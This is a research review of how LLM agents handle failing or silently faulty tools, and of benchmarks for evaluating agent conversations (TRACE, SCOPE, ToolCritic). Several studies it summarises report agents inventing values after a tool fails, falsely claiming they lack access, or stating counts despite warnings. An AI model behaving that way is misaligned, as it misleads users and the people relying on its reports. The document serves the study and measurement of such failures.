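Real services often return plausible but false values. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly faulty requests to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high. Three silently dropped a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault.

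No agent could detect such a fault from the response alone, but further queries can expose it. Suppose a calendar holds 40 meetings in December, six of them with Priya. A working API returns 6 for meetings with Priya and 34 for meetings without her, which add up to 40. If the API ignores the filter for people, all three queries return 40, and 40 + 40 is not 40. Dip and colleagues use the general form of this check:

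N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Here N is the count that the API returns, A is "in December" and B is "with Priya". The check misses any fault that still lets the counts add up. For example, a calendar that returned results from last week's copy would pass, because all three counts would be out of date in the same way. An agent can also detect a false confirmation from ModifyEvent by searching the calendar again afterwards.

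Dip and colleagues then had seven open models answer counting questions about a catalogue of 400 records, with faults built into the server. Without any protection, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. That figure is no measure of carelessness, since nothing in the response looked wrong. What happened when the agents did receive a warning is more revealing:

| Condition | Wrong answers |
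|---|---:|
| No protection | 74.0% |
| Warning that the result failed the check | 70.1% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The program withholds the faulty count | 1.7% |

The agents often mentioned the warning but still gave the number. Permission to decline helped only when combined with the warning. With permission alone, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

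### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a fault, changed their plan and recovered. It tested six models on 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In each trial with a fault, one call timed out, reported a missing tool, rejected a renamed argument, or returned a corrupted value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

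The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials without an injected fault, partly because the simulated services produce errors of their own. If agents would have reported a problem in that same share of trials without the fault, the corrupted value led to a report in about 44% of the remaining trials ((58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8)), compared with 88% for error messages. Some of the misses were unavoidable, since a list with one item missing usually looks complete.

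Kraishan counts a run as recovered if it reaches the same final state as the same model without a fault. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Runs with a missing tool matched a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs of the same task. This measure is of little use for corrupted values, because the corruption changed only what the agent received. An agent that told the user a false price but took no wrong action would count as having recovered.

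Kraishan also compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plan 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was about the same.

ToolMaze has 400 tasks, each run without a fault and with four kinds of fault. Its wrong values contain something an agent could spot, such as a negative stock count or an internal contradiction. Zhu and colleagues ran each model with a standard prompt and with a prompt that warned of possible failures and explained how to handle them. These are the shares of tasks completed:

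| Model and prompt | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong value | Permanent wrong value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
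| MiniMax M2.7, standard | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7, warned | 55.5% | 44.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% |

The standard prompt probably makes the agents look worse than they are. It requires them to complete every part of the task, but in a quarter of the tasks a permanent fault leaves no other way to finish, so an agent can pass only by stopping and reporting the fault. The longer prompt explicitly allows this.

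Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result, but this did not change how often agents noticed a fault. The ToolMaze prompt may have worked better because it describes what to look for and what to do next. ToolMaze's wrong values are also easier to recognise than a number that is 30% too high.

### How often agents state values they did not receive

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests only what an agent tells the user when it can't get a value. Each of its 1,024 items is a request for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model has to call the tool, and every call returns the same unusable response, so retrying never helps. Two of the eight types of failure have an error status, and the other six have a success status.

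Another model sorts the replies into four groups. For a balance that comes back as "#Zx!!", they would be:

- **Honest report**: the agent says that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- **Unfaithful refusal**: the agent says that it has no access to account balances, although the tool's description says it does.
- **Hedged**: the agent gives a value with a warning that it may be wrong.
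- **Fabrication**: the agent gives a value without a warning, whether it is an invented $4,182.30 or "#Zx!!" itself.

Fabrications and unfaithful refusals together make up the dishonest rate. The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the value returned by the tool. Of the 688 items that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide, 97 received a dishonest reply, or 14.1%. The number depended almost entirely on the type of failure:

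| Failure | Status | Dishonest replies, of 86 | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | success | 39 | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | success | 20 | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired | success | 16 | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | success | 12 | 14.0% |
| Empty result | success | 7 | 8.1% |
| Response cut off | success | 3 | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0 | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0 | 0.0% |

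The model never made up a value after an explicit error. The overall rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, but the second figure comes from a simpler procedure and a different selection of items. Smaller models tended to have higher rates.

These rates count errors of very different seriousness as fabrications, and the published tables do not separate them. If an agent replies "The balance is [REDACTED]", the user can see that something is wrong, whereas an invented $4,182.30 could lead them to overdraw the account. The two types of failure with the highest rates are also the ones that put something in the answer field for the agent to copy, so copied placeholders may explain much of the total.

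Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, or six replies out of 688, by requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. The rates were 4.5% and 6.5% in two versions that asked the model to verify the response without naming a failure status. The status line works because the value is visibly unusable. It would probably help little with the ignored filters in Dip and colleagues' experiment, where the count looked normal and permission to decline had no effect without a warning.

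### ToolRobustBench and the stage at which a call fails

ToolRobustBench covers disturbances before and after the tool call. They fall into four families with 14 subtypes in all, and each subtype has a light, a medium and a heavy version. The benchmark's 15,456 instances are model outputs, not separate tasks. Each of seven models contributes 2,208, based on 48 undisturbed tasks per family. The tools run locally and always return the same results.

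When a call fails, a program looks for the first stage at which it went wrong: choosing the tool, understanding its description, filling in the arguments, or interpreting the response. If an agent chooses the wrong tool and then fills in arguments for it, the scoring traces the wrong arguments back to the choice of tool. These are the results by family:

| What is disturbed | Example | Success | Most common first error |
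|---|---|---:|---|
| Tool descriptions | A code in place of the tool's name | 91.8% | Wrong tool, 89.1% of failures |
| User's request | A distracting second goal | 77.3% | Wrong tool, 89.9% |
| Running conditions | A timeout after part of the response | 68.8% | Misjudged state of the run, 97.6% |
| Returned result | A missing field or competing values | 45.5% | Incorrect argument, 91.7% |

Without disturbances, the models succeeded 97.9% of the time. They coped well with changed names and descriptions but badly with damaged results.

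Knowing the stage at which a model fails can help a developer choose a remedy. When Zheng and colleagues added readable aliases to disturbed tool names, GPT-5.4 mini completed all 30 test tasks, up from 21. They also asked it to reason step by step about the arguments on 30 tasks with disturbed requests. Its score stayed at 21, as one would expect if the model usually fails by choosing the wrong tool.

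The low score for damaged results partly reflects how ToolRobustBench defines success. The agent has to recover the original answer, even if the needed field is missing from the response. In the hardest subtype, where parts of the evidence are missing, the average success rate was 14.2%. At the heavy level, at least one model succeeded on only one of 48 items. A human annotator thought the answer could not be even partly recovered in 13 of 20 heavy cases.

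Zheng and colleagues conclude that these failures do not come from systematically unrecoverable tasks. That is reasonable for the light version, where the annotator judged all 20 sampled cases at least partly recoverable, but not for the heavy version. An agent that truthfully says the evidence is missing would fail here, although Sethi and colleagues would count that reply as correct.

### ToolFailBench and surprising values from working tools

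*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether an agent wrongly distrusts a tool that works. Despite its name, it contains no broken tools. Its 1,000 tasks cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what a model is likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. The other 250 are control tasks, which the agent should answer without a tool.

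A rule-based program and two language models label each response, and the majority decides. There are four failure labels: skipping a needed tool, ignoring its result, adding invented information, and calling a tool unnecessarily. A response to the first 750 tasks counts as clean if the agent calls the right tool and uses its result. These are five of the 19 models:

| Model | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented information | Control: unnecessary call | Control: correct |
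|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% | 97.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% | 98.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% | 8.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% | 0.00% |

Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean use among the 19 models. Like most of the others, it failed mainly by not calling the tool, rather than by ignoring the result.

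The 89-point gap is between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B on the control tasks. An unnecessary call fails the task even if the answer is right, so Llama's 91% failure rate may include correct answers. Soni describes the Llama models' behaviour as "Always-Call", which doesn't quite fit the 70B model. It made a valid call in about 76% of the tasks that needed one and 78% of those that didn't, so its calls seem to have little to do with whether a tool was necessary. Qwen and Llama are similar in size here, so the difference between them probably comes from their training.

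An agent can't satisfy all of these benchmarks just by being more or less trusting. ToolFailBench rewards it for accepting a surprising share price, but an outdated price from a faulty service could look the same. An impossible value at least gives the agent a reason to reject it. A developer who trains an agent to be sceptical should also check that it still accepts correct but unexpected results.

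### The agent's own mistakes

An error message does not always mean that the tool is at fault. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, describe seven error patterns that originate with the agent. They ran each API call several times to reduce the effect of server problems. Here are the seven patterns with examples from the calendar:

| ToolScan's pattern | Calendar example | Does the calendar return an error? |
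|---|---|---|
| Insufficient calls | Moves the meeting but doesn't tell Priya, as the user asked | no |
| Incorrect argument value | Passes 422, the software training, instead of 417 | no |
| Repeated calls | Makes the same successful search three times | no |
| Incorrect argument name | Writes "event" instead of "event_id" | yes |
| Incorrect argument type | Passes the text "four one seven" as a number | yes |
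| Incorrect function name | Calls a function named "MoveEvent", which doesn't exist | yes |
| Invalid format | Writes a call that the program can't read | yes |

The last four can be found by comparing the call with the tool descriptions. ToolScan makes this comparison before running a call and sends the agent a description of any problem, which improved the models' success rates. Finding the first two requires knowing what the user wanted. In one of Kokane and colleagues' examples, a user asked for jokes about food and GPT-3.5 requested the category "workplace", which is a valid call. Across the models tested, insufficient calls were the most common problem.

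Whether a behaviour is a mistake depends on the test. ToolScan counts an identical repeated call as an error, but in ToolMaze the agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault. An "unknown argument" message is also ambiguous, since the agent may have invented the name or the developer may have changed it. An evaluator needs the tool description as well as the call and the response to decide who is at fault.

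*CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates errors caused by the model from errors in the environment. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a scheme from web API testing that also has a category for misinterpreted output. If an agent reads an empty result as proof that there is no meeting, the error would belong in that category, because the fault began with the tool and the agent made it worse.

### How realistic the faults and labels are

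Developers choose how often each fault occurs, and this choice can determine the result. Sethi and colleagues used equal numbers of all eight fault types, and their model was dishonest in 97 of the 516 cases without an error status, or 18.8%. If 90% of failures in a real service came with an error status, the overall rate of dishonesty would fall from 14.1% to about 1.9%. The rates for individual fault types are therefore more useful than the overall rate.

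Injected faults also tend to behave more simply than real ones. Kraishan's faults occur once, so the next call works, while those of Sethi and colleagues never go away. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) is somewhat more realistic, with timeouts that clear up on half of all retries and permission errors from a real operating system. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) looks for faults that already exist in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. The researchers audited 63 tools automatically but reported results only for the 15 tools, with 198 test cases, that two of them had checked by hand.

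The same fault can be harder to notice in one run than in another. Suppose a search wrongly places the budget meeting on Friday. The agent can notice the contradiction if a later response gives the correct day, but in some runs no later response does. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can differ in this way even when the fault and the outcome are the same. A fair test of whether agents notice faults would record what evidence each agent had before it answered.

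The labels add further uncertainty. Sethi and colleagues checked their judge, a larger model from the same family as the one tested, against an annotator on only 30 items. On requests the tool could fulfil, the two agreed 94.4% of the time, which in so small a sample must mean 17 out of 18. On requests outside the tool's scope, the annotator rejected all ten of the judge's labels of unfaithful refusal, so the main results leave such requests out.

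Kraishan first tried to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, but the judge and a human agreed too little (a kappa of 0.47). Kappa was 0.69 for the simpler question of whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Soni's three raters also reached 0.69 overall. Their kappa for unnecessary calls was only 0.23, despite 95% raw agreement, because most models rarely make such calls.

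Dip et al. and Zheng et al. avoid model judges by computing the correct answers in advance. This makes the scoring reproducible but doesn't determine what should count as correct, as the missing evidence in ToolRobustBench shows.

In ToolFailBench, ToolRobustBench and *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, the test also ends when the agent answers, so the transcripts don't include the user's reaction. They could help test evaluators that check an answer against the tool's response, but not evaluators such as SPUR, which need that reaction. TRACE's tool-failure conversations include it.

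## Datasets of failing conversations for testing evaluators

Testing an evaluator requires failed conversations and a record of what went wrong in each. For TRACE, Shourya and colleagues had language models write the conversations from scratch. Other researchers insert errors into good conversations, or let agents attempt hard tasks and then label the agents' mistakes. The method affects which errors the benchmark contains, how reliable its labels are, and whether the conversations include a user's reaction.

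### The labels in TRACE

Each conversation in TRACE has four labels:

- **Tool execution**: correct, incorrect because of the agent, or incorrect because of the tool.
- **Agent behaviour**: appropriate or not appropriate. If a tool fails, an agent behaves appropriately by admitting it and proposing an alternative.
- **User satisfaction**: satisfied or dissatisfied. The user counts as dissatisfied even if the agent made a mistake and later put it right.
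- **Overall verdict**: good or failing.

Tool execution, agent behaviour and user satisfaction allow 12 combinations, of which Shourya and colleagues consider eight plausible. They developed these into a catalogue of situations. The paper's introduction mentions 26 error cases in addition to correct conversations, but the catalogue lists 25 errors and one correct case. Here are six of the 26, applied to the budget meeting:

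| Situation | Calendar example | Tool execution | Agent | User | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent moves the right meeting | correct | appropriate | satisfied | good |
| BadParams / Silent | The agent passes the number of the software training | incorrect, agent | not appropriate | satisfied | failing |
| BadParse / Silent | The search returns Wednesday, and the agent tells the user Tuesday | correct | not appropriate | satisfied | failing |
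| Context Amnesia | The agent asks again for a time the user has already given | correct | not appropriate | dissatisfied | failing |
| Hallucination Fallback | The search times out, and the agent makes up a date | incorrect, tool | not appropriate | satisfied | failing |
| Tool Unavailable | The calendar is down, and the agent apologises and suggests an alternative | incorrect, tool | appropriate | dissatisfied | failing |

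The agent in the last row does everything right, but the conversation is labeled as failing, so an evaluator that judges only the agent's conduct is marked wrong for calling it good. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) avoids this problem by attaching an explicit criterion to each test item. When a service fails through no fault of the agent, the criterion requires only that the agent attempted the action, so the agent passes.

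In 11 of the 25 error cases the user is satisfied, which makes these conversations hard negatives. Their errors differ greatly in seriousness. In "Superfluous Tool Calls", the agent makes irrelevant calls but the final answer is fine, so the only harm is wasted time and computing. For an evaluator, missing this error is a much smaller mistake than missing an invented date.

All 182 good conversations follow the single correct case, in which the tool works, the agent makes no mistake and the user is satisfied. None contains an outage that the agent handled well, or a user annoyed by a justified refusal. An evaluator can therefore mark every conversation with a complaint as failing without raising a false alarm. This makes TRACE a weak test of whether evaluators recognise good work in difficult circumstances, although it is a good test of whether they find failures.

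### Writing and filtering the conversations

TRACE uses the 28 tools from ToolTalk, a Wikipedia search from MINT and a calculator from API-Bank. For each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1 received a description of a situation and one group of related tools, such as the calendar tools. The model then wrote the whole conversation, including the user's messages and the tools' responses. The conversations are short, averaging just under four turns.

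People checked 231 of the 682 conversations. One professional linguist and one of three authors compared each conversation with its description, and another author settled disagreements. The 191 conversations that matched form the "gold" part of TRACE.

The two annotators agreed on 80.7% of conversations, which is better than chance, but not by much (Cohen's kappa was 0.385). Chance agreement is high because most conversations matched. Two annotators who each approved 80% of conversations at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

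They also judged only whether the conversation matched the description, not whether it had failed. A second opinion on the verdicts would be useful, especially for the debatable cases above.

For the remaining 451 conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 did the checking and kept 375, the "silver" part. On the gold data, 93% of the conversations it accepted really did match. Accepting everything would have given 83%. If the 93% holds for the silver part, about 26 of its conversations do not match their labels. Claude Sonnet 4 was also checking some of its own work:

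| Conversations written by | Kept by people | Kept by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 of 143 (81%) | 222 of 248 (90%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 of 88 (85%) | 153 of 203 (75%) |

People kept a slightly larger share of DeepSeek-R1's conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4 clearly favoured its own. This may be a bias, but DeepSeek-R1's share of the silver part may also have been harder. Shourya and colleagues found three situations too ambiguous for automatic checking in Claude's version, so they used only DeepSeek-R1's conversations for them in that part.

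The result is 39 good and 152 failing conversations in the gold part, and 143 good and 232 failing in the silver part.

### Failures that the transcript does not show

One of the three ambiguous situations is "Wrong Action Silent". The agent calls the right tool with the right arguments, the tool confirms the action, and the user is happy, but nothing has happened. Take two conversations in which ModifyEvent returns the same confirmation and every message is identical. They differ only in the calendar afterwards:

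```
Successful call:  {"417": "Budget meeting, Thursday 15:00"}
Silent failure:   {"417": "Budget meeting, Wednesday 10:00"}
```

TRACE would label the first conversation good and the second failing. An evaluator that reads only the transcript receives the same text both times, so if it always gives the same text the same label, it gets exactly one of the two right, however capable it is. Shourya and colleagues suggest adding a record of the world's state, such as a list of the user's reminders, so that an evaluator could compare the tool's confirmation with what actually changed.

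The human annotators could accept such conversations because they had read in the description that the action had failed, but an evaluator doesn't get the description. "Trusted Wrong Fact", in which a tool returns a false but normal-looking answer, has the same problem. If all 11 satisfied-user situations were equally common, these two would make up about 18% of the hard negatives, and an evaluator could detect them only if the generated text happened to contain a clue.

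The same limit applies to an evaluator that receives only part of a transcript. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into the work of agents that handle patient records, producing 416 faulty runs with correct counterparts. Language models that read only the final answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones when the error left the answer unchanged, and they also flagged 56% of the correct runs. Together, the models and a rule-based program with access to the full patient record detected 97% of the inserted errors.

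### SCOPE

Shourya and colleagues also developed an evaluator, SCOPE (Structured Conversation Observation for Performance Evaluation). It extends SPUR, which learns criteria from the user's signs of satisfaction, to the agent and the tools. It has four steps:

1. **Finding areas.** A language model reads ten labelled conversations and names up to five areas to judge, such as error handling or tool use.
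2. **Extracting reasons.** For each training conversation, the model explains in each relevant area why the conversation was good or failing.
3. **Writing criteria.** The model condenses the reasons into criteria, removes duplicates and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. If a problem is serious enough to ruin the whole conversation, the model marks the criterion as "make-or-break" and its weight becomes 100.
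4. **Judging new conversations.** The model scores how strongly each criterion applies. SCOPE divides each score by the maximum, multiplies it by the weight, and averages the results separately for the good and the bad criteria. The conversation is good if the good average is higher.

The weight of 100 allows one serious error to outweigh a lot of praise. Suppose there are 12 good and 12 bad criteria, with a maximum score of 10. The agent has moved the wrong meeting and the user is delighted. Six good criteria apply, each with a weight of 8 and a score of 8, so the good average is 6 × 8 × 0.8 / 12, or 3.2. The only bad criterion that applies concerns faulty tool use:

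| Weight of the tool-use criterion | Score | Bad average | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.67 | good |
| 100 | 8 | 6.67 | failing |
| 100 | 3 | 2.50 | good |

The third row shows that the published formula does not guarantee a failing verdict if the model gives the problem a low score, although the paper says a make-or-break criterion guarantees one whenever it applies. The weight also has no effect if the model doesn't notice the error.

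### How well evaluators do on TRACE

Shourya and colleagues compared SCOPE with SPUR, G-Eval and a reward model. G-Eval prompts a language model to rate each conversation from 1 to 5, with 3 as the cut-off. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was trained on preferences between answers and gives each conversation a score. The researchers chose its cut-off using the training conversations. In each of five rounds, they used 226 conversations for training and 340 for testing.

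They call a conversation easy if the user's satisfaction matches the overall verdict. The hard negatives make up about a quarter of the conversations, judging by how the scores combine. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Evaluator | Easy cases right | Hard negatives found | Overall accuracy | All failing conversations found | False alarms on good conversations |
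|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward model | 86% | 70% | 82% | 84% | 18% |
| G-Eval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 37% | 77% | 67% | 0% |
| G-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 86% | 42% | 76% | 66% | 0% |
| SPUR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 2% | 69% | 54% | 0% |
| SPUR, GPT-4.1 | 87% | 0% | 67% | 53% | 0% |
| SCOPE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 32% | 79% | 70% | 2% |
| SCOPE, GPT-4.1 | 90% | 42% | 79% | 71% | 1% |

SCOPE with Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 178 of the 182 good conversations (98%). Only 61% of the conversations it marked as good were good, so it must have marked about 292 (178/0.61) as good. About 114 of those were failing conversations, so it detected about 270 of the 384 failing conversations.

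SPUR found almost none of the hard negatives, as expected from a method based on the user's reaction. Its overall accuracy was about the same as that of an evaluator that marks every conversation as failing, which would be right 68% of the time. Such an evaluator would also find every hard negative, so scores on hard negatives need to be read together with the false alarms. The reward model's 70% is impressive, but the model also rejected almost one good conversation in five.

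Shourya and colleagues conclude that SCOPE did best overall because its F1 score was 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the reward model. But their F1 score measures how well an evaluator identifies *good* conversations. For identifying failing conversations, the reward model's F1 score is about 0.87 and SCOPE's is about 0.82 or 0.83, depending on the language model. The better choice also depends on how common failures are in the service using the evaluator.

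The published results for SCOPE disagree on how many hard negatives it found with GPT-4.1. The main results table gives 42%, but the table for the ablation study, in which the researchers removed one step at a time, gives 0%. The 42% is almost certainly right. Both tables give an overall accuracy of 79%, which SCOPE could not have reached without finding some hard negatives, because getting 90% of the easy cases right would give only about 68%.

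In the ablation study, removing the make-or-break weight lowered SCOPE's overall accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 79% to 64%, which is worse than SPUR. Removing the step that finds areas raised it to 80%. The wider range of criteria therefore helped only in combination with the heavy weight for serious errors.

SCOPE and the reward model both benefited from training conversations that the same two models wrote from the same 26 descriptions. SCOPE's criteria reflect this. One penalizes a conversation if "essential tools are unavailable", which is TRACE's own rule about outages. SCOPE might do worse on errors outside the catalogue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 are also old, so the scores are weak evidence of what an evaluator built on a current model could achieve.

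### Inserting errors into good conversations

A researcher can change one step of a good conversation instead of writing a whole failing one. The researcher then knows the label in advance and can use the good original as a comparison.

This is how Hamad and colleagues produced the 2,400 faulty dialogues for ToolCritic from the SGD dataset. Their eight error types are:

- calling the wrong tool
- calling a tool before the user has given the necessary details
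- getting a required argument wrong
- getting an optional argument wrong, leaving it out or adding one the user did not want
- claiming to have done something without calling a tool
- delaying a call although all the details are available
- making up information instead of looking it up
- contradicting the tool's result

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which inserted the errors, tended to place them early in the dialogue or in tool calls that were common in its examples. An evaluator could have exploited this pattern, so Hamad and colleagues chose each position at random and told the model where to put the error.

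ToolCritic combined dialogues containing inserted errors with 2,400 unchanged ones and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to detect and explain the errors. The model was tested on dialogues cut off after each turn, where it judged the latest reply. This made errors rare, as they would be in practice. The model found about 90% of the inserted errors, and about 80% of its error reports were correct.

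The faulty dialogues end with the agent's mistake, so they include no user reaction. Unlike TRACE, they can't be used to test whether an evaluator is misled by a user who says thank you.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents the TRACE trajectory method, which judges an agent's reasoning step by step. It was developed independently of the TRACE dataset. The method stores every tool call and its result in an "evidence bank". A language model then checks whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from the evidence collected so far, and identifies which evidence the final answer needed. If an agent makes three calls and the answer depends on only two of them, its efficiency is 2/3.

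To test the method, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o add steps to correct solutions from two existing benchmarks, GTA and m&m's. This gave them 761 and 735 trajectories, after three language models had approved each one:

| Type of trajectory | From GTA | From m&m's |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct and efficient | 168 | 374 |
| With an unnecessary step | 171 | 361 |
| With an unsupported thought | 251 | – |
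| With an unavailable tool and a sensible reaction | 171 | – |

Few of these would make a conversation fail. The prompt for adding unnecessary steps requires the final answer to remain correct, and reacting sensibly to an unavailable tool is good behaviour. Since the description mentions no bad reactions, an evaluator that always answered "sensible" might get a perfect score on the unavailable-tool part.

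The evidence bank helped identify unnecessary steps. On GTA trajectories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 56% to 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 86% to 95%. Larger models benefited less because they were already better at finding the relevant results in a long transcript.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why an evaluator should be tested on the original, correct runs as well as the faulty ones. The study simulates a customer service desk with 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply is identical to the one in the original run. For instance, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, then sends the usual confirmation.

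A language model that received only the request and the reply marked between 34% and 76% of these runs as failing, depending on the type of fault. It marked the corresponding good runs as failing just as often, because it had received the same text for both, so these rates are not evidence that it detected the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate on the good originals from the rate on the faulty runs, which gives zero here.

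When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it found all 200 faults and raised no false alarms on the 100 good runs. But when the agent added an invented promise to its reply, the model detected it only 18% of the time. TRACE does not allow this kind of comparison because its good and failing conversations describe different events, so an evaluator might partly be responding to differences in tone or length.

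### Labelling the mistakes of real agents

Researchers can also run agents on difficult tasks and have people label what goes wrong. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) did this in *TRAIL* with 148 records of agents searching for information online or fixing software. Four experts identified 841 errors and marked the place, type and seriousness of each. Labeling a record, including four rounds of checking, took almost two hours, or more than 270 hours for the full set.

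The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on identifying both the type and location of errors. The task is hard partly because some records contain several million tokens, far more than the models could read at once.

Only four of TRAIL's 148 records contain no error, so it can hardly test whether an evaluator recognises a flawless run. It is more useful for testing evaluators on individual steps, because about 70% of them have no labelled error. Formatting mistakes and ignored instructions account for 42% of the errors, while failures of the system or its tools are rare. Deshpande and colleagues note that some of the rare errors are the most damaging and suggest creating more examples artificially.

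Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, reduced the human work by having language models look for errors first. The models judged 225 runs, most of them from the online shop in τ-bench. Three data scientists then assessed the 1,131 error reports, with one person per run after a first batch of 15 runs that all three labelled:

| Judge | Right place and reason | Right place, wrong reason | No error there | Total |
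|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 250 | 112 | 68 | 430 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 157 | 109 | 187 | 453 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 | 248 |

This took 20 to 30 minutes per run, and the annotators agreed well on the shared batch (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). It saved time because nobody looked for errors that the judges had missed, so Counsel can be used to measure precision but not recall.

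Qwen3-235B pointed to a real error in 87% of its reports, slightly more than the 84% for GPT-OSS-120B with high effort. But GPT-OSS-120B found 362 real errors and Qwen3-235B only 216, so Qwen3-235B must have missed at least 146, and the number that both judges missed is unknown.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has labels for every step and can measure both. It contains 1,000 runs by five models, 528 unsuccessful and 472 successful, with 8,509 steps in total. Two people labelled each step independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.767. A quarter of the runs are customer service conversations from τ²-bench, which include tool calls and a simulated customer. These conversations, 124 unsuccessful and 126 successful, are probably the closest natural counterpart to TRACE.

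A step can be correct, neutral or incorrect. If a valid web address returns an error, the step is neutral, so the agent isn't blamed for the fault as it would be under TRACE's overall verdict. If the agent makes a mistake, later steps are also incorrect until it corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Fan and colleagues found that language models used as evaluators were biased towards positive labels and often confused neutral steps with errors.

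### Comparing synthetic and natural failures

Natural failures show what agents get wrong in practice, while synthetic ones let researchers test rare errors and know exactly where they are. An evaluator that does well on synthetic failures may not do as well on natural ones, which matters for anyone using TRACE.

*DataTrace* (2026) directly compares natural and synthetic faults for agents that look for the cause of faults in data systems. The natural faults were almost all wrong logic that produced no error message, while the synthetic ones were mostly structural and often visible. The distributions of fault types did not overlap, but the models ranked in the same order on both sets. This is encouraging for comparisons between models, though the natural set had only ten incidents, and the models were looking for faults in data, not judging conversations.

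Hamad and colleagues tested ToolCritic on real mistakes made by three models, which revised their replies after receiving its feedback. Claude 3 Sonnet's success rate rose from 14% to 28%, Mistral Large 2's from 7% to 11%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 5% to 10%. However, the two Llama runs differed so much that one of them probably scored zero.

These gains show that ToolCritic noticed some real errors but not what share of them it found. A manual check of 100 dialogues with Claude 3 Sonnet allows a rough estimate. The published percentages fit a total of 45 replies:

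| Result of ToolCritic's feedback | Replies |
|---|---:|
| Corrected an error | 12 |
| Improved a reply that was already correct | 12 |
| Made no difference | 13 |
| Introduced an error | 3 |
| Missed an error | 5 |

ToolCritic found 12 of the 17 replies that clearly contained an error (71%), compared with about 90% of the synthetic errors. Of its 40 interventions, 12 concerned a real error and another 13, which had no effect, may have. Its precision was therefore between 30% and 63%, compared with about 80% on synthetic errors. The sample is small, but these results suggest that the synthetic test was too easy. Hamad and colleagues suspect that the model may recognise some error types by features of the artificial data.

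*CatchBench* (2026) proposes checking for this problem by building a simple detector that responds only to traces of the insertion process. If the detector can separate the faulty items from the clean ones, the benchmark is partly measuring how well evaluators recognise the insertion method. This check would be useful for TRACE, where an evaluator could learn how Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 typically write a satisfied user in a good conversation and in a failing one.

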